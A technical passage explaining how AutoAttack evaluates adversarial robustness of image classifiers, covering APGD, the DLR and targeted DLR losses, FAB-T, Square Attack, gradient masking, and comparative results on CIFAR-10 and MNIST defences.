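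The practical benefit is larger than these small margins, because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which PGD version will do best. The results below are for PGD without momentum and for APGD, both with cross-entropy, on four CIFAR-10 defences: Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and the defences from Chan and colleagues (2020), Mustafa and colleagues (2019), and Zhang and Xu (2020).

| Defence | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD |
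|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

The largest step works worst against Chan and colleagues' defence but best against Mustafa and colleagues'. APGD comes within 0.1 points of the best result on both without tuning. The step rule matters much less under ℓ2. On each of the five CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein attacked under that norm, all six PGD versions and APGD gave results within about 0.2 points of one another when run with the cross-entropy loss.

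Changing the loss strengthens the attack more than changing the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 4.4 points for PGD and 5.5 for APGD, though two models account for about half of APGD's drop. On one, from Pang and colleagues (2020), robust accuracy fell from 85.58% to less than 1%. On Mądry and colleagues' network, DLR was slightly weaker than cross-entropy. The loss also makes a difference on recent models. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked two strong CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered robust accuracy from 70.28% to 68.23% on one and from 73.48% to 71.61% on the other.

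Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is better than PGD. On five of seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, their fixed-step PGD reached a lower robust accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy. But Croce and Hein had already attacked one of those five, a network by Carmon and colleagues, with the same loss, the same ε and the same total of 500 steps per image. Their APGD reduced its accuracy to 61.47%, while Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%. The two papers' results for PGD with a step size of ε/4 nearly agree (61.86% and 62.02%), so something probably went wrong in Doldo and colleagues' APGD run. Three of PGD's other four wins are by more than 10 points and may have the same problem, while the fourth is by 0.2 points.

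Doldo and colleagues' criticism of the original comparison is fairer. PGD can use its budget better if it restarts from a new random point as soon as it detects a cycle, and Croce and Hein's version did not do this. In Doldo and colleagues' tests, though, these restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. Stopping at a cycle is more useful for saving time, since it cuts the number of steps by more than 90% on some models without changing the result.

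### Why APGD lost on some models

With cross-entropy, at least one PGD version beat APGD on 11 of the 43 models. The margin was less than 0.1 points on five of these models and 2.2 to 6.8 points on the other six. On those six, PGD without momentum did best with the extreme step of 2ε. Croce and Hein think that these defences distort the loss so that following its gradient increases it only briefly, a form of gradient masking. PGD with a step of 2ε then works more like a random search. Every step moves each pixel value to one end of its range, and over hundreds of steps some of the resulting images are adversarial.

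APGD starts with the same step size but soon loses this advantage. On a jagged loss surface, the loss rarely rises for several steps in a row, so APGD halves the step size, returns to the highest-loss image it has found and searches nearby, where the gradient is still misleading.

Momentum seems to weaken APGD even more. On Zhang and Xu's model, PGD with a step of 2ε reduced accuracy to 62.52% without momentum and 68.88% with it, compared with 69.36% for APGD. On all five CIFAR-10 models where APGD lost by a wide margin, adding momentum to PGD removed more than four-fifths of its lead. A likely reason is that momentum stops each pixel value short of the end of its range, so the search covers a smaller region. Momentum barely affected PGD on the sixth model, a classifier of handwritten digits, which suggests that the halving rule caused APGD's defeat there.

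No rule for choosing the step size helps when the gradient is exactly zero. On a model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every pixel value. With that loss, all six versions of PGD and APGD left the model's accuracy at 78.94%. With the DLR loss, APGD reduced it to less than 45%.

A gradient can also point an attack in the wrong direction without vanishing. Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, studied losses that subtract one logit from another, as the CW loss does. If one term has a much larger gradient than the other, it dominates the direction of the step and can lead the attack away from adversarial examples. They found this problem in 6 of 17 defences. Attacking the two terms separately lowered robust accuracy by up to 2% more than the best single attack in their comparison.

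### Settings that could be better

Croce and Hein fixed APGD's constants once for all models, and others have kept them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the attack with a starting step of 2ε and ρ = 0.75. These values are not necessarily the best. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tuned the checkpoints for a related attack with an automatic search, and the best first checkpoint tended to come later than APGD's 22%.

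Changing the direction of each step can improve APGD further. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) replaced APGD's direction with a combination of the current gradient and earlier search directions, and the new attack succeeded more often than APGD on 63 of 64 models from RobustBench. The new attack often changed which wrong class it was pushing an image towards. APGD rarely did, so APGD can spend a whole run on one wrong class when another would have been easier to reach.

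## APGD-targeted and the loss it maximises

APGD-targeted (APGD-T) runs APGD, the gradient attack that sets its own step size, once for each of up to nine wrong classes. It maximises a new loss from Croce and Hein, the targeted difference of logits ratio (targeted DLR). The design addresses two problems that changing the step size cannot fix: the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish, and an untargeted attack can use its whole run on a wrong class that it cannot reach.

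### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A classifier with *K* classes turns its logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image with correct class *y*, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j},$$

and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left( \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y \right).$$

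A step along the cross-entropy gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones. The weight on each wrong logit is the probability of that class, and the weight on the correct logit is the sum of those probabilities. When the correct class has a probability near 1, all the weights are near 0. An ℓ∞ attack needs only the signs of the gradient, so it can still use a tiny one, but a computer rounds a small enough number to exactly zero, which loses the sign.

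Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant can make PGD fail without changing the network's decisions, since the highest logit stays the highest. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced another of AutoAttack's attacks, points out that the loss gradient at a correctly classified image shrinks towards zero as the constant grows and, on a real computer, reaches zero at some finite constant. A network can therefore look robust to PGD just because its logits are large.

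The limit depends on the precision of the arithmetic. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the value of λ beyond which the computer replaces $e^{-\lambda}$ with zero. It is about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit (the usual choice for these attacks) and 744 in 64-bit.

Suppose a classifier gives an image a logit of 10 for the correct class, 8, 5 and 1 for three other classes, and 0 for the remaining six. The correct class has a probability of 87.5%. The gradient is −0.125 on the correct logit, 0.118 on the logit at 8 and 0.006 on the logit at 5, so the attack has a clear direction.

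Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the gap between the top two 20 and the weight on the second class about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Software computes the weight on the correct logit as the probability of that class minus 1. In 32-bit arithmetic this probability rounds to exactly 1, so the weight is zero, and the attack works only to raise the second logit, not to lower the correct one. Multiplying by 100 makes the gap 200, which is above the limit of 103, so every weight is zero and PGD cannot move the image. In 64-bit arithmetic the weight on the second class would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is nonzero and so still has a sign. In 16-bit arithmetic, multiplying the logits by 9 would be enough to make every weight zero.

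### Rescaling the logits of a real defence

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on the CIFAR-10 network of Atzmon and colleagues (2019), on which every cross-entropy attack had failed. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone brought the measured robust accuracy much closer to the true value. Since division does not change the network's decisions, the difference came entirely from the attack.

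Yu and colleagues tested a version of this correction that doesn't require searching for the right divisor. At each step, they divide the logits by the gap between the two highest and treat that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, this turns both the original logits and the multiplied ones into 5, 4, 2.5, 0.5 and six zeros, which gives the correct class a probability of 67%. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, robust accuracy was 79.12% under PGD with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.15% with the rescaled loss, close to the 39.77% that RobustBench reports for AutoAttack.

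The same rescaling lowered robust accuracy by 0.45 to 3.18 points on the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues attacked under ℓ∞. They attribute these drops to smaller rounding errors. That explanation is convincing for Atzmon and colleagues' network but less certain for the others, because dividing the logits also changes the weight of each wrong class in the gradient.

Logits can be too small as well as too large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a defence that gives some training images more weight than others, and attacks it by multiplying the logits by 10. According to the paper, this restores the gradient. But larger logits would saturate the probabilities further, so the original logits were more likely too small. If the logits in the example were 100 times smaller, each wrong class would have a weight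 between 9.8% and 10.6%, and the attack would push towards all nine at once.

### The CW and DLR losses

Carlini and Wagner had already observed that cross-entropy attacks fail against networks with large logits, according to *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021). The loss named after them, CW, uses the logits directly:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i .$$

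This difference is positive exactly when the classifier gets the image wrong. In the example it is 8 − 10 = −2. It contains no exponentials, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident.

The CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein warned that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Multiplying the logits by a moderate constant, such as 100, does little harm because it leaves the signs of the gradient unchanged. A more likely problem is that the scale varies from one altered image to another. If the attack finds an image on which every logit is half as large, a CW loss of −2 rises to −1, although the ranking of the classes is the same and the second class is no closer to the first in relative terms.

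The DLR loss removes the effect of scale by dividing by a second difference of logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit, $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest, and so on. The numerator is the CW loss with its sign reversed. Each part of the denominator has a purpose:

- It is a difference, so adding a constant to every logit changes neither the numerator nor the denominator.
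- It grows in proportion to the logits, so multiplying them all by a constant cancels out.
- It uses the third-highest logit because the second would make the loss useless. For a correctly classified image, the numerator is already the highest logit minus the second highest. Dividing it by itself would give −1 everywhere, with no gradient.

For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. In the example it is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and rescaling the logits does not change it:

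| Logits | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 5, 1 and six zeros | 0.133 | −2 | −0.4 |
| The same, divided by 2 | 0.406 | −1 | −0.4 |
| The same, multiplied by 100 | 0 (in 32-bit arithmetic) | −200 | −0.4 |

Croce and Hein compared CW and DLR on 43 models, taking the best result from several versions of PGD and APGD. CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a model and never more than 5 points better, so DLR is the safer choice. But DLR is not always stronger: on Atzmon and colleagues' network, Yu and colleagues' PGD lowered accuracy to 40.07% with CW and only to 45.10% with DLR. This happened even though that network best illustrates the problem of scale.

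*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concludes that no single loss is reliable enough. In its tests, an attack that switched between cross-entropy and either CW or DLR during a run was always stronger than the corresponding single-loss attacks, by an average of 1.05 points with CW and 1.39 with DLR.

### The targeted loss

APGD-T replaces the highest wrong logit with that of a chosen target class *t*:

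$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)} .$$

The denominator has to change as well. If the target ranked third and the denominator were still $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$, the loss would again be −1 wherever the image is correctly classified. Replacing $z_{\pi_3}$ with the average of the third and fourth largest logits prevents this, whichever of the two is the target.

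In the example, the denominator is 10 − (5 + 1)/2 = 7. The loss is −2/7 for the target class with logit 8 and −5/7 for the one with logit 5. For the one with logit 1 it is −9/7, so targeted DLR, unlike the untargeted form, can fall below −1. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change these losses.

The loss becomes positive when the target class's logit exceeds the correct class's. The attack has then succeeded, even if a third class has the highest logit, because any wrong label counts as a success.

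AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image and runs 100 iterations of APGD for each. With ten classes, these are all the wrong classes, so the ranking makes no difference. Torchattacks sets the number of targets to the number of classes minus one, which is also nine here but would be 99 on CIFAR-100.

APGD-T needs at least four classes because its loss formula uses the fourth-highest logit. The untargeted DLR loss needs at least three, and cross-entropy and CW need only two. CIFAR-10 and ImageNette each have ten classes, but running the attack on a classifier with too few can crash the program.

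### Why one target at a time works better

An untargeted attack usually moves towards whichever wrong class is currently closest, which may not be reachable within the allowed limit. The DLR loss makes this worse. In the example, its gradient has a weight of 0.20 on the logit at 8, −0.12 on the correct logit and −0.08 on the logit at 5, so each step pushes down the logit at 5 as well as the correct one. If the only adversarial examples belong to the class at 5, the attack moves away from them. Targeted DLR aimed at that class has a positive weight on its logit and none on the logit at 8.

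*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) had already analysed this problem for an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs PGD on the plain difference $z_t - z_y$ for each wrong class $t$ in turn.

Their simplest example has one input value and three classes. Increasing the value brings the first wrong class's score closer to the correct class's but never past it within the perturbation limit, while decreasing the value takes the second wrong class's score past it. An untargeted attack that starts in the upper half of the range increases the value until it reaches the limit, where the label is still correct. The attack succeeds from half of all starting points, so two random starts give a 75% chance of success. An attack aimed at the second wrong class always decreases the value and succeeds.

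To see how often this happens, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers of this kind. Where an adversarial example existed, untargeted PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, or 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, while the targeted attack always found one. Good defences leave few wrong classes within reach, so the weakness of untargeted attacks matters most when testing the most robust models.

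Gowal and colleagues also proved that if the classifier is linear over the allowed set, and the set is convex (as it is under ℓ∞ and ℓ2), attacking every wrong class once always finds the best possible change. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is then linear, so an attack that maximises it can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. The untargeted loss takes the largest of these differences at every point, so it can have several local maxima, and an attack that starts in the wrong place can end at a lower one.

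The proof does not cover real networks, which are not linear. But adversarial training tends to make a network nearly linear close to each image, and the experiments fit the theory. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Untargeted PGD, with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the accuracies were 53.70% and 53.07%. Extra restarts had almost stopped improving the untargeted attack.

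The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, a network with added denoising layers looked more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### How much targeting gains

Croce and Hein compared APGD on the untargeted DLR loss, restarted five times, with APGD-T on nine targets. APGD-T was stronger in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The median gain was 2.5 points, but some were much larger. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the CIFAR-10 models, each named after the researchers who proposed it:

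| Defence | Untargeted APGD-DLR | APGD-T |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Ding and colleagues (2020) | 50.26% | 41.74% |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Kim and Wang (2020) | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 31.27% | 32.34% |

The comparison slightly favours APGD-T because it had up to 900 iterations per image, compared with 500 for the untargeted attack. The extra iterations probably explain little of the difference, because Gowal and colleagues found a similar advantage on CIFAR-10 with equal budgets.

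The one exception, Xiao and colleagues' defence, makes the classifier's output change abruptly as the image changes, so its gradients are a poor guide for any target. APGD-T also fell furthest behind another attack on this defence. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, 11.9 points lower than APGD-T did.

That is APGD-T's largest shortfall on the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested. The largest for APGD-CE, which uses cross-entropy, was 89 points. On a network by Pang and colleagues (2020), a single run of APGD-CE left 89.48% robust accuracy and APGD-T left 0%. APGD-T is the better choice for an evaluator who can run only one of the two, but an error of nearly 12 points could still change the verdict on a defence.

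This reliability takes more computing time. Al-Najjar and Jelasity timed both forms on the less robust of the two CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier. Untargeted APGD-DLR lowered robust accuracy to 68.23% in 276 seconds, while APGD-T lowered it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. They also built a faster untargeted attack, which starts with cross-entropy, spends a few steps pushing the image away from the lowest-ranked class, and then maximises DLR. It lowered robust accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, and came within 0.15 points of APGD-T on all three CIFAR-10 networks they attacked under ℓ∞. Those networks had strong defences with usable gradients, so the results don't show that the faster attack would work as well against gradient masking.

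### The exception on MNIST

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the advantage of targeting disappears. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST models at ε = 0.3. The untargeted attack did better on six, APGD-T did better on two, and they tied on one. No difference exceeded 1.41 points.

Gowal and colleagues' work suggests a reason. They compared the gradients at 100 random points around each of several images and found that a typical adversarially trained MNIST network was far from linear, unlike the CIFAR-10 networks. On such a network, even the loss for a single target has suboptimal local maxima, so the number of starting points matters more than the choice of target. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the untargeted attack had five random starts for its one loss, while APGD-T had one start for each target. Gowal and colleagues' targeted attack did better than untargeted PGD, with the same amount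 of computation, on a much smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly.

Croce and Hein kept the targeted form for every dataset. On MNIST, Square Attack was stronger than both forms of APGD-DLR, so the untargeted form would have improved AutoAttack little.

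## How AutoAttack combines four attacks

APGD-CE and APGD-T search in the same way and differ mainly in the loss they maximise, so a defence with misleading gradients can defeat both. AutoAttack adds FAB-T, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

### FAB-T: looking for the smallest change

APGD searches within the perturbation limit ε for a change that raises a loss. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which instead searches for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. In AutoAttack, FAB succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε.

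FAB-T is the targeted form. Let $g(x) = z_y(x) - z_t(x)$ be the lead of the correct class *y* over a target class *t*. The images where this lead is zero form the boundary between the two classes. The real boundary is curved, so FAB-T approximates it with a flat one, using the gradient at the current image $x^{(i)}$:

$$g(x^{(i)}) + \nabla g(x^{(i)}) \cdot (x - x^{(i)}) = 0 .$$

The distance from the current image to this flat boundary is

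$$\frac{|g(x^{(i)})|}{\|\nabla g(x^{(i)})\|_q},$$

where *q* is 1 for an ℓ∞ attack and 2 for an ℓ2 attack. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the flat boundary at the current image.
2. Find the point on it nearest to the current image and the point on it nearest to the original image, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, overshooting the boundary by 5%. The point nearest to the original gets a weight of at most 10%.
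4. If the classifier gets the new image wrong, store it if its change is the smallest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original.

Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 80. Under ℓ∞, the flat boundary is 2/80 = 0.025 away, about 6.4/255. With the overshoot, FAB-T moves each pixel value by about 6.7/255. If the label is now wrong, the attack has found an adversarial example within the usual limit of 8/255. It then shrinks the change to 6.0/255 and searches from there for a smaller change. If the label is still correct, the real boundary was further away than the flat one, and the next iteration computes a new approximation.

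The weight on the original image keeps the search from moving further away than necessary. An earlier attack, DeepFool, also treated decision boundaries as flat, but it had no such weight and stopped at the first wrong label. In tests on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five values of ε each, average robust accuracy under ℓ∞ was 58.81% with DeepFool, 46.07% with PGD and 45.47% with FAB. FAB and PGD each had 100 restarts, while DeepFool had none.

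Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect FAB, because the lead and its gradient grow by the same factor. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues (2020), PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB lowered it to 0.3% without rescaling the logits.

Untargeted FAB needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. FAB-T needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits. AutoAttack runs it on the same nine targets as APGD-T, and again any wrong label counts as a success. Croce and Hein found that, on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, FAB-T with nine targets was stronger than untargeted FAB with five restarts.

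### Square Attack: random search with patches

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's scores. It makes a random change to a square patch of the image and keeps the change if it helps. Each attempt is a query and takes one forward pass through the network. Under ℓ∞, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by ε at random.
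2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, add either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square, then clip the result to the allowed range.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and otherwise restore the old one.
4. Repeat with progressively smaller squares until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

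At ε = 8/255, a red value that began at 0.500 is 0.469 or 0.531 after the first step. If the attack then subtracts 2ε (0.063), 0.531 falls to 0.469. A value already at 0.469 falls to 0.406, and clipping returns it to 0.469. All such values in the square therefore end at the bottom of their range. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these extreme values because successful ℓ∞ changes usually have them.

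The size of the square follows a fixed schedule. AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and allows 5,000 queries, but it keeps the schedule designed for 10,000. With the published schedule, the side lengths in pixels are:

| Queries | Share of the image | CIFAR-10 (32×32) | ImageNette (224×224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 80% | 29 | 200 |
| 11 to 50 | 40% | 20 | 142 |
| 51 to 200 | 20% | 14 | 100 |
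| 201 to 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 71 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 5% | 7 | 50 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 2.5% | 5 | 35 |
| 4,001 to 5,000 | 1.25% | 4 | 25 |

Squares suit attacks on convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole field. A 6×6 square completely covers a 3×3 filter in 16 positions. A 4×9 rectangle has the same area but completely covers the filter in only 14 positions, and a 2×18 strip never does.

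Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each design choice on an ImageNet network with ordinary training. Changing the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with a random sign for each value, took 401 queries on average to succeed. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced the average to 153, and using one sign per colour channel reduced it further to 73. Replacing the initial stripes in this final version with random noise raised the average to 91.

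The ℓ2 version must keep the total change across all pixels within a limit, so it resets one patch to its original values and uses the change this frees to alter another patch more strongly.

Square Attack never computes a gradient, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it under ℓ2 on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for ℓ∞ robustness, where masking makes PGD ineffective. At ε = 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% robust accuracy, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. On a CIFAR-10 defence called logit squeezing, at ε = 16/255, a single PGD run left 27.0% and Square Attack left 7.2%. PGD with 100 restarts left 1.7%, so many restarts can sometimes overcome masking too.

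### The order of the attacks and the worst-case score

AutoAttack first removes the images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. It then runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack, in that order. Melis, Scionis and colleagues explain in *Less Is More?* that each attack receives only the images that have survived so far. A single adversarial example proves that an image is not robust, so attacking that image again would waste time without changing the score.

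Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if the classifier still labels image *i* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 if it doesn't. For *n* test images, including those misclassified from the start, the score is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a s_{ia} .$$

AutoAttack takes the worst result for each image and then averages over the images. This can give a much lower score than any single attack. In the invented example below, the classifier labels all six images correctly before the attacks, and each attack runs on all six:

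| Image | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
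| Robust accuracy | 83% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 17% |

The strongest attacks each leave 50% robust accuracy on their own, but the model classifies only image 6 correctly under all four. Square Attack is one of the two weakest attacks, yet it is the only one that succeeds on image 5.

In an actual run, APGD-CE would receive all six images, APGD-T five, FAB-T three and Square Attack two. AutoAttack would report 83%, 50%, 33% and 17% after the successive attacks. The 33% is the combined score of the first three attacks, while FAB-T alone would leave 50%. *AutoAttack*, the code documentation by Croce and Hein (2020), describes an option that runs each attack separately on the full test set. Evaluators need this option to compare the attacks, because the running totals depend on the order.

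The order of the attacks affects the running time but not the final score, apart from random variation between runs. In the example, starting with Square Attack would use the full 5,000 queries on each of five images, while the usual order uses the full 5,000 only on image 6.

The current set dates from August 2020. Before then, AutoAttack used the untargeted forms of FAB and of APGD with the DLR loss. Croce and Hein replaced them to make the evaluation faster and more accurate, and to extend it to datasets with many classes.

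### The cost of a surviving image

An image that survives goes through every attack in full. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass computes a gradient:

| Attack | Budget | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| APGD-T | 9 targets × 100 iterations | 900 | 900 |
| FAB-T | 9 targets × 100 iterations | 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
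| Total | | 7,800 | 1,900 |

FAB-T needs a second forward pass in each iteration to check whether the new image is adversarial. An image that survives all four attacks requires about 9,700 passes in total, leaving out a few for setup and final checks. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, those 5,000 images alone require about 48.5 million passes.

Measurements agree with this count. Melis, Scionis and colleagues recorded an average of 6,683 passes per image on a network where 67.8% of the images survived. Full runs on those images account for nearly all of that average (0.678 × 9,700 ≈ 6,577). A robust network therefore takes longer to test than a weak one of the same size.

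### The 2020 study of 49 models

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper on 48 models, by more than 10 points on 13 of them and by more than 30 on eight of those 13. On the remaining model, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, compared with a published 52.81%. The published figure came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which needs far more computation than AutoAttack.

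Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, so sampling error could explain a few of the small differences, but not differences of 30 points. The models were not a random sample of the field, because some researchers did not reply to requests for their models or could not supply them.

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately. The last column below gives the largest gap between an attack and the best single attack on the same model:

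| Attack | Models with a lower score than published | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 21 of 49 | 89.5 points |
| APGD-T | 45 of 49 | 11.9 points |
| FAB-T | 39 of 49 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 88.5 points |

The paper gives Square Attack's largest shortfall as 70 points, but its appendix contains a larger one. On a model by Pang and colleagues (2019), tested at ε = 0.02, Square Attack left robust accuracy at 88.55%, while APGD-T reduced it to 0.01%.

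The attacks fail on different models, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), no adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
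| Chan and colleagues (2020) | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |

Carmon and colleagues' network is a typical example of adversarial training with extra data. APGD-T alone found almost every adversarial example that the four attacks found together. The other three lowered the score by a further 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000. FAB-T was nearly as strong on its own, but it succeeded on almost the same images as APGD-T.

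On Pang and colleagues' network, FAB-T avoided the problem with cross-entropy as fully as APGD-T did. On Xiao and colleagues' defence, FAB-T found no adversarial examples, so the accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. FAB-T's flat approximation of the boundary helps little where the output changes abruptly. Square Attack did best on this defence, and a longer run later lowered the accuracy further. The gradient attacks succeeded on another 1.94% of the images.

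Wang and Zhang's model is the closest of the five to the invented example. FAB-T was the strongest single attack, but the combined score was 1.84 points lower than the score under FAB-T alone, so the other attacks fooled the model on some images where FAB-T failed.

### How much the other attacks add to APGD-T

The study includes 28 CIFAR-10 models tested under ℓ∞ at ε = 8/255 or 0.031. On 20 of them, adding the other three attacks lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points or less compared with APGD-T alone. It lowered accuracy by 0.65 to 4.26 points on seven more, and by 13.84 points on Xiao and colleagues' model. For seven of these eight models, the published robust accuracy was more than 10 points too high.

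Under ℓ2, APGD-T alone matched AutoAttack's score on all five CIFAR-10 models. The study did not include ImageNette, so the closest evidence comes from two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. AutoAttack's score was 0.1 points lower than APGD-T's on the ℓ∞ network and the same on the ℓ2 network.

APGD-T may not be enough even for an adversarially trained model. Square Attack gave scores 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than APGD-T on eight of the nine MNIST models, and both attacks reached zero on the ninth.

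Melis, Scionis and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on newer CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images. The results below are for ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, converted from their attack success rates to robust accuracy. Each column adds one attack to those before it:

| Network | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square Attack | Time for the first two | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
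| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 556 s | 2,452 s |
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.2% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 140 s | 545 s |
| XCiT-L12 (a transformer) | 60.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 1,392 s | 6,041 s |
| Sparse ResNet-18 with obfuscated gradients | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 13.7% | 197 s | 693 s |

On the first three networks, all adversarially trained, FAB-T and Square Attack took about three-quarters of the time and broke at most one more image. With only 1,000 images, the test could easily have missed a true effect of up to about 0.3 points. On the fourth network, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by 9.6 points.

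Melis, Scionis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks are not worth the computation on standard robust models without obfuscated gradients. Leaving them out is reasonable for repeated tests during development, but the final score should come from all four attacks, because an evaluator usually can't be sure in advance that a new defence doesn't obfuscate its gradients.

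## Running AutoAttack and checking the run

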